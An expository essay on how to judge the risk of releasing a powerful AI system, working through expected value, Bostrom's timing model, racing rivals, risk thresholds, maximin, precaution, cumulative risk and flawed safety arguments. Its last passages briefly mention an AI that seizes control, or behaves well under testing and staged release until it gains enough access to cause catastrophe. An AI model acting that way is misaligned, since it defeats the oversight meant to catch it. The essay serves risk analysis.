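The answer does depend on whose gains and losses the company counts. Suppose success would bring its owners $100 billion. They can't lose more than they own, so suppose catastrophe would leave them $500 billion worse off than success. Their break-even risk is then 20%, twice the world's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

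### When everyone could die

Economists often value protection from death by what people will pay to avoid small risks. US agencies use a figure of about $10 million per life. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, by this measure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the catastrophe in the example were human extinction, cutting the risk from 5% to 3% would be worth $200,000 to each American. A year's wait would then be worthwhile unless it cost more than twice the country's annual output. Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tried, even with no weight on future generations.

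How much risk people should accept in exchange for prosperity depends on how much they value becoming richer. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but carry a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If the value of extra income falls off faster than that, the limit drops to 2% or less. That limit rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because people would be exchanging one risk of death for another.

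Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a stricter conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to build AI that can do all human work if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. This conclusion changes if there is no upper limit to how good a year of life can become. A proof that the risk can't be zero could matter to such a planner, but the decision would still depend on how much risk remained.

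Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction, gives a much more permissive analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now would then raise life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or when p is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

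He also calculates how long to wait. In his simplest model, if the risk starts at 5% and falls by half each year, the best delay is 6.8 months. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is 2.6 years. Roughly, people should wait while the risk is falling by more per year than their yearly chance of dying from something else. In the model, people have 40 years left on average, so that chance is 1/40, or 2.5%. If the risk in the example kept falling by two-fifths a year, as it does from 5% to 3%, the best delay by the same formula would be just over two months.

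This result depends heavily on the 2.5%, which is too high for the next few years. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Using 0.75% in the formula gives a best wait of about two and a half years. The best wait is longer still if future generations count, because they lose little from a delay. If the only risk from waiting were a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the best wait would be more than six years.

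In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want, and he would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that the choice of ethical framework had determined the answer in advance, and another argued that the model omits outcomes worse than death. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this framework all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. The objection about consent would apply even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right, since a patient may refuse an operation that would raise her life expectancy.

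### Rivals who do not wait

These calculations assume that waiting reduces the risk. If a rival is about to release a similar system anyway, waiting may change only who releases it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which a company races to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose that coming first is worth $100 billion to the owners of either company and coming second is worth $20 billion. The owners would die in a catastrophe too, and they count that as a loss of $3 trillion. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, releasing first is worth 0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $3 trillion, or −$55 billion. Letting the rival go first is worth −$131 billion. Each company therefore prefers to release, because it faces the same risk if its rival goes first, although both would be better off if neither released.

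This reasoning fails if the rival might wait too, or if a second release adds to the danger. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. An enforceable agreement to wait would also change the calculation, though Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving work to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes. A pause that came too early could also leave people unwilling to accept one later. He favours a short pause once the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself.

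### Limits fixed in advance

Under an expected-value rule, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. Regulators in many industries instead limit the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds.

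If a regulator set a limit of 1% in the example, the company couldn't release the system at 5%, 3% or 2%, whatever the benefit. Many industries add a lower limit. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

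Suppose the company has reached 1% and could buy a monitoring system for $60 billion that would halve the remaining risk. This would save $50 billion on average, so a company that maximised expected value wouldn't buy it. Under ALARP it would have to, because $60 billion isn't grossly out of proportion to $50 billion. It could refuse if the system would save only $1 billion. Critics call the principle vague, and it doesn't define where the line falls between these two cases. They also say it can cause harmful risk aversion and stifle innovation.

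A company that sets its risk limit after estimating the risk will be tempted to choose a limit above the estimate. Setting the limit first removes that temptation but gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits, and note that regulators may have to make their own estimates to check compliance. The example supports having regulators set the limit, since the owners' break-even risk was twice the world's. A national regulator has a milder form of the owners' conflict of interest if most of the people at risk live abroad.

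Other industries offer little guidance on how low to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues found range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. They also warn that if each company counts only the risk it adds to what competitors are expected to release, companies may behave recklessly partly because they expect others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers already use such comparisons widely and inconsistently.

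A limit is also only as useful as the estimates people compare with it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies use them mainly to help set capability thresholds. Two years later, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues found no consensus on how best to model AI risk. They explain that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how most failures would happen, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one attempt to produce estimates quickly, in which a language model plays several experts and the researchers average its answers. Such estimates are easy to repeat, but the simulated experts may share the model's mistakes.

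*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 if nobody took further measures, and for five even with practical measures in place. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

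Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as expert beliefs rather than real-world frequencies. Their broad definition of a catastrophe includes both more than a million deaths and financial losses of more than $100 billion. At $10 million a life, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A regulator therefore can't compare these percentages directly with a limit on irreversible catastrophe.

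The impossibility proofs matter here only if the limit on risk is zero, because a company with a general-purpose system could never show that it had met that limit. Under any higher limit, even one in a billion, the company would have to show by other means that the risk is low enough.

### Rules that ignore probability

If the estimates are this poor, the company might prefer a rule that doesn't need them. To apply such rules to the example, divide the 5% chance of a flaw into a 2% chance of one that a year's work would find and fix, and a 3% chance of one that it would miss. The outcomes, in billions of dollars compared with never releasing, are:

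| Choice | No flaw | Flaw that a year's work would fix | Flaw that a year's work would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1,000 | −9,000 | −9,000 |
| Wait a year, then release | 950 | 950 | −9,050 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule the company would never release, because the worst outcome of not releasing is zero. It would make the same choice even if the chance of a flaw were one in a trillion. If it had to release eventually, it would release now rather than wait, because a catastrophe after a year's delay is $50 billion worse than one today.

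The usual objection is that nobody could live by this rule, since even crossing a road can end in death. The rule's defenders reply that it suits only unusual choices. The philosopher John Rawls limited it to cases where people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gaining more than they can be sure of, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. A release that might cause extinction could meet the first and third conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on how much people need the benefits, and someone with a fatal illness may need them badly.

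Under *minimax regret*, the company compares each outcome with the best one it could have had in the same circumstances. The difference is the regret, and the company picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If it never releases the system, its largest regret is the $1 trillion it gives up when the system has no flaw. Its largest regret is $9.05 trillion if it waits and $9.95 trillion if it releases now, so this rule also favours never releasing.

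Bostrom's life expectancies give the opposite result. Someone who refuses superintelligence that would have worked loses 1,360 years, while someone who accepts it and dies at once loses 40. Minimax regret therefore favours launching even if the chance of death is 99.9%, whereas maximin forbids it even at 0.1%, because living 40 more years is better than dying today.

The standard objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the company could also put the system in charge of the whole economy, which would gain $20 trillion if the system had no flaw and lose $40 trillion if it had one. The largest regret from never releasing rises to $20 trillion, because the company would be giving up a larger gain. The largest regret is $19.05 trillion for waiting, $19 trillion for releasing now, and $40.95 trillion for the new option, so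 the rule now favours immediate release. A supporter can reply that people do judge decisions by the alternatives that were available, and that the company should remove reckless options before applying the rule. But the company then needs another rule to decide which options are reckless.

The *precautionary principle* has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The company therefore could not cite the uncertainty of its 5% estimate as a reason not to pay for safeguards. In the strong form, nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown that it is safe. Yampolskiy places this burden of proof on developers, and here too the impossibility proofs matter only if "safe" means zero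 risk. Navaie takes an intermediate position, that the more severe and harder to reverse the possible harm is, the stronger the evidence should be.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that even a small chance of enormous harm should be taken seriously, and compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite its engineers' warnings. Critics argue that such a principle would let anyone forbid anything by describing a large enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which is a fair answer if the risk is 5% but not if it is one in a trillion.

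Precaution can also count against delay, because people die while they wait for better medicine. But a company that waits can still release the system later, whereas one that releases it too early can't undo a catastrophe. That is a reason to favour waiting while the risk is falling, and a much weaker one once the risk has stopped falling.

### Many small risks

A small risk from one release can become a large risk over many. If each of n releases has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% each, 70 releases give about a 50% chance. Five companies releasing 14 systems each would together reach that level, even if each company considered its own risk small.

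The expected-value calculation favored releasing the system at a 2% risk of catastrophe. If the company accepted the same risk with every later system, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe would pass 50% at the 35th release. Part of the problem is that the calculation counted only the loss from one system. An irreversible catastrophe would also destroy the benefits of every later system. If ten more systems would have been worth $700 billion each, the loss L rises from $10 trillion to $17 trillion and the break-even risk falls from 10% to 5.9%. The third year of waiting, which previously saved less than its $50 billion cost, would now reduce the expected loss by $68 billion.

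If the risk per release stays above some fixed level, however low, a catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run. But the risk doesn't have to reach zero to prevent this. Suppose the first release has a 1% risk, and each later one has half the risk of the one before. The sum of the risks, 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, never exceeds 2%. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be larger than that sum, so the chance of never having one is at least 98%.

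People have some chance of surviving an endless series of independent risks, each below 100%, if and only if the risks have a finite sum. The chance of surviving a release with risk p is 1 − p, which is never more than e^(−p), so the chance of surviving every release so far is at most e raised to minus the sum of their risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of surviving them all is zero. If the sum is finite, the risks from some point on add up to less than 1, which leaves a chance of surviving all of them.

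This answers a common argument that any risk above zero must eventually end in disaster. The impossibility proofs don't rule out a series of risks that keeps shrinking without reaching zero. But the company would have to improve its safety faster than its systems became more dangerous, and nothing guarantees that it will.

In practice, the sum of the risks also doesn't have to be finite, because nobody will release infinitely many systems. If the risk were 1% for the first release, 1/2% for the second, 1/3% for the third and so on, the sum would be infinite, yet the chance of a catastrophe in the first thousand releases would be only about 7%. A regulator should therefore care about the total risk over some period. To keep the total from 70 releases below 1%, it would have to limit each one to about 0.014%. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar approach in the US space industry, which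 replaced limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. If every system relies on the same safety method, the main uncertainty may be whether that method works. In an extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the method fails and the first release ends in catastrophe, and a 99% chance that every release is safe. The total risk is then 1%, however many releases follow. Real cases fall between this extreme and full independence. A safe first release is some evidence that the method will work for the next system, but weaker evidence if that system is much more capable.

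### Doubt about the safety argument

Suppose the company improves its system and presents an argument that the risk is now one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

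If a company argues that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, the estimate should also include the chance that its argument is flawed. With a 1% chance of a flaw, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if there is one, that possibility adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. The one-in-a-billion risk is negligible by comparison, so the total risk is about 500,000 times what the company claimed.

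A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed that the report had neglected a bias in its evidence. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence that such collisions are safe, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. When the researchers corrected for this bias, the estimated risk was still tiny, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean the machine is dangerous.

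The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. For a collider, people have to imagine unknown physics, whereas a safety argument for an AI system can fail in known ways, such as when a model behaves differently in tests. The 5% in the example is still a guess, but a guess as low as one in a million would be hard to defend.

A second argument can reduce the doubt. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The contribution to the risk then falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000. But if half of the flaws that could invalidate the first argument would also invalidate the second, the risk falls only to about 1 in 4,000. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to establish the danger while another assesses it neutrally.

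One objection is that this approach would forbid everything, because no argument that an action is harmless is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way this could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own reasoning may be wrong. But if it would raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

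Human error rules out p = 0 even for a company that has a formal proof of safety, and showing this doesn't require a theorem about halting. Careful people therefore had no reason to be certain of control even before the impossibility results.

### Failures that people can and cannot repair

Expected value is a good way to judge failures that people can repair, such as a mistaken payment that a company can refund. Gains and losses average out over many payments, so the company can budget for the mistakes. The principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) gives it a reason to keep lowering the error rate.

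Irreversible failures don't average out, because later gains can't make up the loss. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers would get no second attempt at aligning a superintelligence that had taken control. For such failures, a limit on the total risk from all releases is a better rule. Someone outside the company should set that limit, and the company's risk estimate should include the chance that its safety argument is wrong. Below the limit, expected value can still help the company decide when to release. Maximin and minimax regret depend too much on which outcomes and options someone lists, but a rough version of maximin is reasonable if the estimates are worthless and people can do well without the system.

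Irreversibility also makes information more valuable. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if its harms are irreversible. In the example, suppose a year's work could detect the 2% of flaws but not fix them, so the company would have to cancel the release if it found one. Waiting would still be worth $630 billion on average, compared with $500 billion for releasing now. But if the company would release the system whatever it found, waiting would be worth only $450 billion, because the delay would reduce the value of the release and the findings wouldn't change the decision.

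Bostrom likewise recommends adjusting the launch date to test results rather than fixing it in advance. In one of his models, a system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 95% risk will usually fail several tests in a row, so the policy delays its launch. If a system keeps passing, the policy launches it early. But the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and either would be far above the 1% limit in the example.

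Releasing the system in stages, with few customers and tight limits on what it can do, makes some failures repairable, but only if small failures come first. A system that behaves well until it has enough access to cause a catastrophe would pass every stage.
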